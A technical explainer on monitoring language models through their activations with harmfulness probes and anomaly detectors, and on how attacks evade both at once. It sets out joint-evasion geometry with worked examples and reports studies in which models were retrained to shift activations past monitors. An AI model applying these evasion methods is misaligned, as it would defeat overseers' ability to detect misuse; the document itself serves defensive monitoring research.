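# Simultaneous evasion of harmfulness probes and anomaly detectors that read a language model's activations

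## How probes and anomaly detectors read activations, and why they were paired

Activation monitoring looks for misuse of a language model by reading its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One kind of monitor, a harmfulness probe, is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and benign text. Another, an anomaly detector or out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, is trained only on benign text and scores how much each new input differs from it.

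A harmfulness probe looks for signs of harm in a model's activations, while an anomaly detector measures how far those activations are from normal use. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that inputs built to fool an anomaly detector also got past harmfulness probes the attack had never targeted. This is surprising because disguising a harmful request well enough to fool a probe ought to produce unusual activations, which the anomaly detector is meant to catch.

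### What a monitor reads

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how, at each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network adds its own contribution, and the running total for that token goes on to the next layer. These running totals are the activations, or hidden states. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the open model that Bailey and colleagues used for most of their harmfulness tests, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 such vectors before the model starts its answer.

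Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction, while others append a string of odd-looking tokens found by an optimizer. The model computes its activations before its output, so a defender can hope to detect the harm in them however the attacker has disguised the text.

Reading activations also takes little extra computation, because the model already produces them and only the detector has to be run in addition. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks were about as accurate as a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

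A defender has to choose which tokens to read. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the prompt is the first whose activations can reflect the whole prompt. What Bailey and colleagues call input-based monitors read only that token, and can stop a request before the answer begins. Generation-based monitors read every token of the answer, so they act later but can detect the harmful content itself. Most of Bailey and colleagues' monitors average scores across layers, and the generation-based ones also average across tokens. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes pool activations across the whole prompt, found that averaging can obscure a short harmful passage in a long prompt, and got better results with designs that keep the highest-scoring tokens.

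### Harmfulness probes

Write h for a single activation and d for its length. The simplest probe needs no training loop at all. The defender averages the activations of harmful examples to get μ₁, averages those of benign examples to get μ₀, and takes the difference:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, score(h) = wᵀh

The product wᵀh measures how far h lies along the line from the benign average to the harmful one. Bailey and colleagues instead use the cosine of the angle between h and w, which does not depend on the length of h. Arditi and colleagues computed their mean-difference directions from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

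*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that this probe ignores how much the activations vary within each class. If benign prompts vary widely along w for an unrelated reason, such as their topic, the two classes' scores overlap even though their averages are far apart. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of probes for true and false statements, gives the standard correction, wᵀΣ⁻¹h. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies around its class average and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the data are noisy. The corrected probe is Fisher's linear discriminant from 1936. The Gaussian anomaly detector below also uses Σ⁻¹, but estimates it from benign data alone.

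Logistic regression also produces a single direction, but it learns that direction from its mistakes:

P(harmful | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and the offset b until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark note that when a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which may not align with the direction along which the model represents the concept.

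A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a small neural network in the same place. With one hidden layer,

score(h) = aᵀ ReLU(Ah + c) + b

where A is a matrix of learned weights, a, b and c are learned too, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Bailey and colleagues use 64 hidden units. For the other two probes the boundary between "harmful" and "benign" is essentially a flat cut through the space of activations, whereas an MLP probe can bend it.

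A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold set by the defender. Bailey and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of benign inputs exceed it, then report the share of harmful inputs that do, which is called recall at 1% false positives. A defender always has benign traffic to calibrate on but may have no samples of the coming attack, so it is possible to fix the false-positive rate but not the recall. The rate has to be low because a chatbot that turned away a tenth of its legitimate users would be close to unusable, and even 1% is often too many. The more familiar AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input outscores a random benign one, averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would deploy, so a detector with an AUROC of 95% can be worthless at 1% false positives. Recall sometimes jumps when the permitted false-positive rate moves from 1%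 to 2%, and Bailey and colleagues flag the cases where it does.

By this measure, probes do well against attackers who aren't thinking about them. Bailey and colleagues trained theirs on plain harmful and benign text, with no jailbreaks, and then tested them on successful jailbreaks of seven types. The average recalls at 1% false positives were:

| Probe | Input-based | Generation-based |
|---|---|---|
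| Mean difference | 39.7% | 71.9% |
| Logistic regression | 84.5% | 95.4% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 90.4% | 96.3% |

The detection rates behind the mean-difference figures varied widely by jailbreak type. The input-based version caught all the many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, but none of the jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a program that evolves prompts from templates.

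### Anomaly detectors

The most common anomaly detector assumes that benign activations form a single cloud with the shape of a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve. The defender estimates the centre μ and the covariance Σ of the cloud from benign data, and scores a new activation by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre, divided here by the number of dimensions:

score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / d

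The Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much benign activations vary along it, so a deviation counts for less where they vary more. If benign activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one dimension and 1 along another, a deviation of 5 from the mean adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the distance along the first and (5/1)² = 25 along the second, before the division by d. If benign activations followed the fitted Gaussian, their average score would be 1. Ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

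Σ is hard to estimate because it has millions of entries when d is in the thousands. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) explain what happens when there are too few samples. A covariance matrix estimated from n samples has rank at most n − 1, meaning it records variation in at most n − 1 independent directions. If n is no greater than d, some directions show no variation, so the matrix is singular and Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions a weight of zero, so an activation could move any distance along one of them without raising its score.

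The remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I

Here tr Σ / d is the average variance across directions and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. The detector becomes most sensitive in the blind directions, which had no recorded variation. With α = 0.1, the value Talur and colleagues used, a step in one of these directions counts ten times as much as an equal squared step in a direction of average variance.

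Talur and colleagues worked on chatbots that must notice requests outside their field, using a language model with 768-dimensional activations. On one dataset, with the same model, the AUROC was 85% when they estimated the covariance matrix from 60 examples and 99% when they used about 30,000. With five examples per category from that dataset, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85% to 94%. Bailey and colleagues use shrinkage because some of their covariance estimates also rest on fewer samples than dimensions. They fit a separate Gaussian to each layer and, in the generation-based version, use that Gaussian for every token.

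A variational autoencoder (VAE) drops the assumption of a single Gaussian cloud. Kingma and Welling introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder network compresses h into a short random code z, and a decoder network rebuilds h from the code. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(h) = E[log p(h|z)] − KL(q(z|h) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds h well from the codes that the encoder, q(z|h), produces. If the decoder has a fixed spread, as in *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019), this means a small squared error. The second term penalizes codes that stray from a fixed reference distribution p(z). The sum is called a lower bound because it never exceeds log p(h), the log-likelihood of h under the model. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders*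 (2018) describes the usual way to detect anomalies with a VAE, which is to train it only on normal data and use the negative ELBO as the score. Activations that the VAE models poorly then score high.

An anomaly detector built on a variational autoencoder (VAE) can miss anomalies even without an attacker. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) confirmed in image experiments that VAEs can assign high likelihood to pictures from a completely different dataset than the one they were trained on. A low anomaly score from a VAE is therefore weaker evidence that an input is normal than the score's formula suggests, although those experiments tested images, not activations.

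### The case for pairing

Training does not constrain a probe's output on activations unlike those in its training data. A linear probe, for example, passes every activation on the benign side of its boundary, however far it lies from those of real benign inputs. An attacker can deliberately search for such gaps. Kramár and colleagues found the same fragility in practice. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and jailbreaks remained a problem even for their improved designs.

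An anomaly detector covers the far-off regions without needing attack examples. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites a benchmark of seven ways a model can misbehave, in which an anomaly score, Mahalanobis distance on hidden states, was the strongest baseline overall. But an anomaly detector can flag a harmless prompt because it uses a rare dialect or a strange file format, and it can miss a harmful request written in everyday English. A detector can learn the difference between unusual and harmful prompts only from labelled examples, which the probe is trained on.

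So each detector seems to cover what the other misses, and a recent experiment partly supports this. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) retrained a model to shift its activations away from the concept a probe detects, such as deception or sycophancy, using only the probe's earlier outputs in the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, probes not used in the retraining caught only 4% of the responses they should have caught. A Mahalanobis detector at the same rate flagged 99.3% of the evasive responses, because the shifts were large.

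Keenan and colleagues then trained another copy of the model with an added penalty on Mahalanobis distance, and this copy evaded the probe and the anomaly detector at the same time. Its activation shifts were less than half as large as the first copy's and more closely aligned with the direction the probe reads. The first result is about the best published evidence for pairing the two monitors, but it held only until training targeted the detector as well.

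Researchers call an attack adaptive when it is designed to evade the detector in use. How far the attacker can take this depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights of the model and the detector, and can compute gradients, which show how to change each number in the input to lower the detector's score. With gray-box access, as Bailey and colleagues use the term, the attacker sees the model's scores for possible next tokens and the detector's score, but no gradients, and has to search by trial and error. A typical user of a commercial chatbot has neither kind of access. White-box results show the worst case, which matters most for models whose weights are public or might leak.

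### Combining two verdicts

A defender can combine the two scores with an OR rule, which flags an input if either score is high. An attacker must then evade both detectors, which is the reason for pairing them. The pair can also raise more false alarms than either detector alone. If each detector flags 1% of benign inputs, the pair flags between 1% (if they flag exactly the same inputs) and 2% (if they never flag the same one). On a million benign prompts a day, that is 10,000 to 20,000 false alarms.

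Where a pair falls in that range depends on what sets off each detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that benign prompts that merely look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a bomb-shaped cake, raise the false-alarm rates of existing detectors. If prompts like these set off both the probe and the anomaly detector, the combined rate stays closer to 1%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1% without measuring the overlap, a defender can set each detector's false-alarm rate to 0.5%, though both lose some recall.

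An AND rule flags an input only if both scores are high. Some published defences use this rule, including JBShield, which Derya and Sunar attack. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate, the pair flags at most 1% of benign traffic, and only 0.01% if their errors are independent. The defender can therefore lower their thresholds. But an attacker needs to evade only the easier detector, so the AND rule removes the protection that motivated the pairing. A successful attack on an AND-rule system is therefore no evidence of joint evasion, in which one input produces the harmful behaviour and passes both detectors.

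### Counting inputs that pass both

Papers usually report a separate recall for each detector, and those numbers often leave joint evasion open. Let r₁ and r₂ be the recalls of the probe and the anomaly detector on the same set of attack inputs. The share that at least one detector flags can't exceed r₁ + r₂, and the inputs that pass both are a subset of those that pass each. Hence

max(0, 1 − r₁ − r₂) ≤ share passing both ≤ min(1 − r₁, 1 − r₂)

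The table shows how much room this leaves at some example values. The last row uses the recalls from Keenan and colleagues' first model, before they added the distance penalty.

| Probe recall | Anomaly detector recall | Lowest share passing both | Highest share passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 96% | 98% |
| 50% | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4% | 99.3% | 0% | 0.7% |

When both recalls are close to zero, nearly every attack input must have evaded both detectors. When either recall is close to 100%, almost none did. Between these extremes, the separate recalls are poor evidence of how many inputs evaded both. Two detectors that each catch half the inputs might together catch all of them, or they might miss the same half, in which case pairing them adds nothing. The bounds don't hold if the two recalls come from different attacks, because one input might fool the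 probe and another the anomaly detector without any input fooling both.

Joint evasion requires an input that passes the detectors and still produces the harmful behaviour. A suffix that scrambled the prompt into harmless nonsense would pass any monitor. Bailey and colleagues therefore check the answers with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates whether an answer is harmful. Keenan and colleagues instead dictated the words of the final response to isolate changes in the activations. Their results show that a model can change its activations to evade a detector, but not whether it could carry out a task of its own at the same time.

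If a share s of the attack inputs produces the harmful behaviour, joint evasion lies between max(0, s − r₁ − r₂) and the smallest of s, 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₂. It is better to measure joint evasion directly, by counting how many attack inputs produce a harmful answer and trigger neither detector.

Some papers multiply instead. Zhang and colleagues report an evasion attack success rate,

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR)

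where ASR is the share of attacks that jailbreak the model and TPR, the true-positive rate, is another name for recall. They call it the joint probability of jailbreaking the model and escaping detection. It equals that probability if success and evasion are independent, or if the recall comes from successful jailbreaks alone. Near zero recall the assumption does no harm. Against HiddenDetect, a detector that compares activations with a direction for refusal, Zhang and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 81% and an eASR of 78% on one model, which implies a recall of about 4%, and the true joint figure can't be below 77% or above 81%. With an ASR of 50% and a recall of 50%, the product is 25% and the truth could be anything from 0 to 50%.

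Bailey and colleagues give a reason to expect dependence. An attack that jailbreaks a model more reliably also makes its outputs more consistently harmful, which may make them harder to hide from a classifier. The attacks that escape detection would then tend to be the ones that failed to produce anything harmful, and the product would overstate the danger. Extending the formula to two detectors with a second (1 − TPR) factor adds another problem, because it also assumes that inputs the probe misses are no more likely than others to get past the anomaly detector.

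## Why two different detectors can share a blind spot: geometry and theory

A probe and an anomaly detector can fail together because neither measures what an activation will make the model do. If some activation scores low on both and still leads to a harmful answer, an attacker can search for it.

### The accepted region of a pair

A detector's accepted region is the set of activations it does not flag. Write P for the probe's accepted region and A for the anomaly detector's. Under the OR rule the pair accepts only the activations that lie in both, P ∩ A. Under the AND rule it accepts everything that lies in either, P ∪ A. Let H be the activations from which the model goes on to produce the harmful behaviour, and R the activations that the attacker can bring about with the inputs available. Against an OR rule, joint evasion is possible exactly when

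P ∩ A ∩ H ∩ R ≠ ∅

that is, when at least one activation belongs to all four sets. "Activation" here covers everything the detectors read, which may be a single vector or the vectors from many layers and tokens.

If the thresholds stay fixed, adding a second detector can only shrink the accepted region, so it never makes the attacker's job easier. But it helps only if the part it removes contains harmful activations that the attacker could otherwise have used. R depends on the attacker's access. For example, an embedding suffix, whose vectors need not match any real words, can reach activations that no typed prompt produces. H is harder to determine, because the defender's training data show which activations ordinary harmful and benign texts produce, but not which other activations would have the same effect on the model's answer.

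A probe can also be accurate on ordinary data while reading something that the model's output only partly depends on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unobserved state. For most combinations of process and model, a trained readout from the activations predicted the sequences better than the model's own output did. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not fully use.

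Unusualness is an equally imprecise proxy for harm. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a reference language model. The attacks were fluent prose, with perplexity at or below the benign range. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of the five thresholds, and all 346 successful jailbreaks passed. This filter scores text, so the result does not carry over directly to detectors that read activations. However, any anomaly detector will miss harmful inputs that look typical in the features it measures.

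Bailey and colleagues repeatedly retrained a probe on all previous attacks, and after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new suffix that evaded it. This counts against the idea that a model has a single "harmfulness direction" and that only activations aligned with it can produce harmful behaviour. If that were true, no input could cause harm and also fool a linear classifier reading that direction. The range of activations that produce harmful behaviour does have limits, however. When the researchers looked for activations that preserved the model's behaviour but were almost orthogonal to the natural ones, they found none.

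### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, a and b, which for benign activations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probe flags activations with a > 2.326. The anomaly detector flags those with a² + b² > 9.21, which lie outside a circle of radius 3.035 centered at the origin. Each detector flags 1% of benign activations, and together they flag about 1.75%.

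Now suppose the model produces the harmful behaviour whenever

0.96a + 0.28b ≥ c

The harm direction (0.96, 0.28) has length 1 and lies about 16 degrees from the direction the probe reads, so the probe is good but not perfect. An activation must be at least a distance c from the benign mean to cause harm, and the nearest harmful point is (0.96c, 0.28c).

At c = 2.0 that point is (1.92, 0.56). Its probe score of 1.92 is below 2.326 and its squared distance is 4, so it passes both detectors. An attacker who minimizes the anomaly score, subject to causing harm, ends up there and evades the probe without targeting it. About 2.3% of the benign Gaussian lies beyond the harm line, so no detector reading these two numbers could flag every harmful point while flagging only 1% of benign ones.

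At c = 2.6 the nearest harmful point is (2.496, 0.728), which the probe flags. The point (2.3, 1.4) is also harmful, since 0.96 × 2.3 + 0.28 × 1.4 = 2.6, but it passes both detectors, with a probe score of 2.3 and a squared distance of 7.25. To find it, the attacker has to accept a slightly larger distance to get a lower probe score. This requires a joint objective that rewards both the behaviour and low scores on the two detectors.

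At c = 2.9 the attacker can still evade either detector separately. The nearest harmful point, (2.784, 0.812), has a squared distance of 8.41, so it passes the anomaly detector, but the probe flags it. The point (2.3, 2.48) passes the probe, but the anomaly detector flags it because its squared distance is about 11.4. No harmful point passes both, because the highest harm score in the region both detectors accept is 2.78, at the corner (2.326, 1.949). Once c exceeds 3.035, all harmful points lie outside the circle, so the anomaly detector catches them without the probe.

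| Harm threshold c | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.42 | Evade both detectors by minimizing the anomaly score alone |
| 2.42 to 2.78 | Evade both, but only by taking both scores into account |
| 2.78 to 3.035 | Evade either detector, but not the pair |
| Above 3.035 | Evade the probe, but not the anomaly detector |

Using both detectors helps in the third row, but that row covers a narrow range of c, and part of the range comes from the extra false alarms. If the defender allows each detector a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%, to guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the thresholds rise to 2.576 for the probe and 10.6 for the squared distance. Joint evasion is then possible up to c = 3.03, almost exactly the limit for the anomaly detector alone at 1%. A defender who measures the overlap and uses the full 1% can lower the limit slightly, to about 2.99. A probe aligned with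 the harm direction would do far better than any of these, since at c = 2.6 it could flag every harmful point and only 0.5% of benign ones. The pair therefore fails at c = 2.6 because the probe reads the wrong direction, not because the limit on false alarms is too strict.

The example also shows why an attack on the probe alone can end far outside the anomaly detector's circle. With c = 2.6 again, an attacker who lowers the probe score by 1 must raise b by 0.96/0.28, or about 3.4, to still cause harm. Lowering a to 0, the benign average, puts b at 9.3, more than three times the circle's radius. Along the harm line, only points with a between 2.06 and 2.33 pass both detectors, so a probe-only attack evades both only if it stops soon after it gets past the probe.

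In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, fooling the anomaly detector also fooled some probes, but fooling probes never fooled the anomaly detector. They sketch a similar geometry as an explanation, which they call speculation. The example adds the condition that harm must begin close enough to the benign mean (c below 2.42) for minimizing the anomaly score to fool the probe. When c is between 2.42 and 3.035, the same attack gets past the anomaly detector but the probe catches it.

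### Dilution in high dimension

A total distance over the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama-3-8B-Instruct activation is a coarse measure. Let D² denote the squared Mahalanobis distance before division by d. If benign activations followed the fitted Gaussian exactly, D² would be a sum of d squared standard normal variables, with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), or about 90.5 for d = 4,096.

Shifting an activation by 5 standard deviations along one direction adds 5² = 25 to the average value of D², which is only 0.28 of its ordinary spread. The 1% threshold is about 4,310, and the shift raises the chance of exceeding it from 1% to about 2%. A probe that reads exactly that direction would flag 99.6% of the shifted activations at the same false-positive rate. The anomaly detector would need a shift of nearly 15 standard deviations to catch even half of them.

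Dilution raises the limit on joint evasion in the two-dimensional example. The probe and harm rule stay the same, but a and b are now two of 4,096 coordinates, and the others are irrelevant to harm. If those other 4,094 coordinates contribute their average of 4,094 to D², a² + b² can reach about 215, up from 9.21, without the anomaly detector flagging the input. Joint evasion then works up to c ≈ 6.3 instead of 2.78. If the attacker could also set the irrelevant coordinates to their benign means, the limit on c would be about 20.6.

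That last attack exploits the fact that the mean gets the lowest anomaly score even though, in high dimensions, almost no benign activation lies near it. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) illustrates this with 15 points placed near the centre of 1,400 draws from a 20-dimensional Gaussian. Mahalanobis distance gives these points low anomaly scores, but a typicality test, which checks whether a point lies at the usual distance from the mean, can flag them. A defender could likewise flag scores that are too low. This would stop an attacker from shrinking the other coordinates too far, but it would not prevent dilution, because the attacker could aim for a typical total score.

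Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen proved a general version of the dilution argument in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016). They assumed that outliers differ from the majority only within a small subspace, and compared the squared distances of one outlier and one ordinary point. As the number of dimensions p grows, the average gap between the two distances stays fixed, while the spread of the gap grows like 2√p. Their formula implies that the chance of the outlier scoring higher tends to one half, although they describe it as falling towards zero. For the 5-standard-deviation shift in 4,096 dimensions, the chance is about 58%.

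A better anomaly detector cannot avoid this problem entirely. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an observation with standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions and a shift of squared length κ in an unknown direction. If κ is small compared with √d, no test can guarantee a detection rate meaningfully above its false-positive rate for every possible direction. Thresholding the total squared length, as the Gaussian anomaly detector does, is the best possible test for the worst-case direction. Here d is 4,096, so √d is 64, while κ is 25. To guarantee reliable detection in every direction, the shift's length must be large compared with the fourth root of d, which is 8 standard deviations here.

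A detector can do better in some directions by doing worse in others, and a probe is an extreme case of this. Dilution is therefore also a reason to add a probe, which limits the attacker to moderate shifts in directions that the probe does not read.

Using more tokens also makes the shift easier to detect. By the rate in *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026), the shift needed for detection falls with the square root of the number of independent observations. Suppose the same 5-standard-deviation shift appears at each of 100 answer tokens and everything else varies independently between tokens. Averaging the 100 anomaly scores cuts their spread from 90.5 to about 9, so the 25 that the shift adds is 2.8 times the spread. Averaging the activations first and then computing one distance would work better still, because it would preserve the shift and cancel most of the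 noise. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so both gains would be smaller in practice.

Ren, Fort and colleagues measured dilution in trained networks in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 photographs and used Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs from a similar dataset, CIFAR-10. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each principal direction of the training data, so they could see how much each direction contributed. The unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like familiar images, and the terms for those directions made up a large enough part of the total to obscure the difference. The detector's AUROC was 75%.

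Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a broad background Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class, so that uninformative directions roughly cancel. This raised the AUROC to 81%. On a test with chatbot requests and a pre-trained language model, the AUROC rose from 75% to 92%. After the researchers fine-tuned that model on the task, plain Mahalanobis distance already reached 98% and the correction no longer helped, perhaps because fine-tuning had removed the uninformative directions.

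The remedy does not apply directly to a monitor with a single benign Gaussian, because the class and background distributions would be the same and the difference would be zero. The defender would need a second reference set, such as general text, as the background.

A detector can also avoid dilution by measuring fewer features. In 15 dimensions the standard deviation of D² is only about 5.5, so an increase of 25 stands out. Derya and Sunar compute a 15-number fingerprint based on the model's refusal direction and score it by Mahalanobis distance. They hope that an attack cannot suppress refusal while keeping the fingerprint normal. The features must be well chosen, however, because a shift outside them adds nothing to the score.

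Discarding dimensions can also discard evidence of an anomaly. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) observe that the method does poorly on low-dimensional features. They propose that anomalies often appear in directions that are unimportant for the network's main task and in which ordinary data barely vary, so even small deviations count heavily. Ren and colleagues found the reverse, but both can be true because different anomalies appear in different directions. An attacker who can see the detector can choose to change activations along high-variance directions while avoiding changes along low-variance ones.

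### Real activations are not Gaussian

These figures are for an ideal Gaussian, and real activations differ from one in several ways. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that the activations entering a language model's MLP blocks are mostly single-peaked and close to Gaussian, but with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) examines individual coordinates with extremely large values, which the model's residual connections carry through most of its middle layers. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations as a collection of local regions instead of a single Gaussian, each region with its own centre and a few directions of variation.

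Such departures can easily enlarge the accepted region. An ellipsoid fitted around several clusters also includes the empty space between them, so an activation there can get a low anomaly score even though no benign input produces anything like it. Variation in distance from the mean can also enlarge the region. If the distances of benign activations varied by 5% from input to input for some reason outside the Gaussian model, D² would vary by about 10%, or 410, which is more than four times its spread under that model. The defender would then have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%.

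*Mahalanobis++* (2025) documents a problem of this kind in image models. Feature vectors varied in length much more than the Gaussian assumption allows, and length strongly affected the anomaly score, so unusual inputs with short vectors escaped detection. Scaling every vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussian made many of these inputs detectable.

High dimension does not explain every failure. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on a medical imaging task, in a layer with more than 400,000 activations. The researchers suspected the dimension and reduced it, but detection did not improve. They concluded that the data were hard to fit with a Gaussian. The 0.28 figure therefore illustrates that a substantial shift can be hidden in the total, and should not be taken as a prediction for any particular model.

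### Tramèr's reduction: detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

The geometry doesn't settle whether a good enough detector could close the gap. The best-known theoretical reason to doubt it is in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021). Researchers had long struggled to build image classifiers that keep the right label when an attacker slightly alters the image. Many turned to a task that seemed easier, letting the classifier reject suspicious images instead of labelling them. Tramèr proved that, with unlimited computing time, the option to reject at most doubles the size of alteration a classifier can withstand.

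His detector is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust on an input x at radius ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Given such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at radius ε/2:

1. Take an altered input x̂, which lies within ε/2 of some unknown original x, and run the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
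2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not reject, and output the label it gives there.

The label is always correct. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The detector is robust at that radius, so any label it gives there is correct. The search always succeeds because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the detector fails on some share of the data, the new classifier fails on at most the same share. This closely parallels a result in coding theory that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

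For a neural network, the search requires solving an intractable optimization problem for each rejected input, so nobody could use the resulting classifier in practice. However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data appears to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an inefficient detector robust at ε.

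He uses the theorem to check published claims. For each of 14 detectors, he calculated how robust a classifier the reported results would imply, and for 12 of them it would be far more robust than any known classifier. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against alterations of size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

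Weak attacks cannot inflate the results of defences with mathematical guarantees, and these results match the theorem well. The best certified classifier reached 39% at one radius, and the best certified detector reached 37% at twice that radius.

The reduction applies to a monitored language model if we treat the probe as a classifier with the labels "harmful" and "benign", and the anomaly detector as its option to reject. Suppose that every altered version of a harmful request, up to some radius, triggers either the probe or the anomaly detector. The same search then yields a probe that works without any anomaly detector up to half that radius. The proof treats each input separately, so it still holds if the attacker alters only harmful requests. Therefore, if an anomaly detector makes a fragile probe robust up to some radius, a probe that is robust on its own up to half that radius can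 be built from the same training data. Bailey and colleagues' 70 rounds of retraining give some reason to doubt that such a probe will be built soon.

None of this proves that a given pair of detectors fails. A robust probe may well exist, in which case the reduction is no obstacle, and doubling the radius could matter a great deal in practice. The theorem also needs a measure of distance and a limit on how far the attacker may go, and a jailbreak suffix of arbitrary content has no natural limit of this kind. The theorem further assumes that alterations leave the correct label unchanged. That is reasonable for a slightly altered photograph, but a small change to a jailbreak can make the model refuse instead of giving a harmful answer. If the defender accepts altered prompts that no longer work, the search may find one, and the constructed probe will then label a working jailbreak "benign".

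### Newer results on the limits of detection

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss drop the distance limit and let the attacker submit any input. They explain that Tramèr's reduction does not apply in this setting, partly because both sides have limited computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a "transferable attack" when the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's computing budget. A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender within the budget mislabels and none can tell from ordinary inputs. It would evade a probe and an anomaly detector together, along with any other monitor within that budget.

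The proof treats the contest as a game in which the attacker picks an input and the defender answers with a label and a flag. The defender scores for correct labels and for flags that separate attacks from ordinary inputs, roughly the two jobs that a probe and an anomaly detector divide between them. Each side has a near-optimal strategy that chooses at random among only a few programs. If the defender's best achievable score is low, the attacker's strategy is a transferable attack; if it is high, the defender's strategy becomes a defence. The theorem does not determine which case holds for detecting harmful prompts, so it is not evidence for or against relying on a pair of detectors.

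The result changes when the task is to generate an answer instead of a label, since a question can have several valid answers. Gluch and colleagues use cryptography to construct a task in which every fixed defence fails but a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input succeeds. A probe and an anomaly detector with frozen weights and thresholds are fixed defences. The construction is artificial, but it gives some theoretical support to defences that do extra computation on suspicious inputs.

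In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that harmful prompts can be undetectable to a filter that reads them from outside the model and runs much faster than the model. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that takes a set amount of sequential computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on models specially constructed to solve the puzzles and follow the hidden instructions.

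This theorem doesn't cover activation monitors, because they read the model's internals. Once the model has solved the puzzle, its activations may contain the instruction, and a probe that uses little compute could find it there without solving the puzzle again. If anything, the theorem supports monitoring activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the instruction will take a form the probe recognizes.

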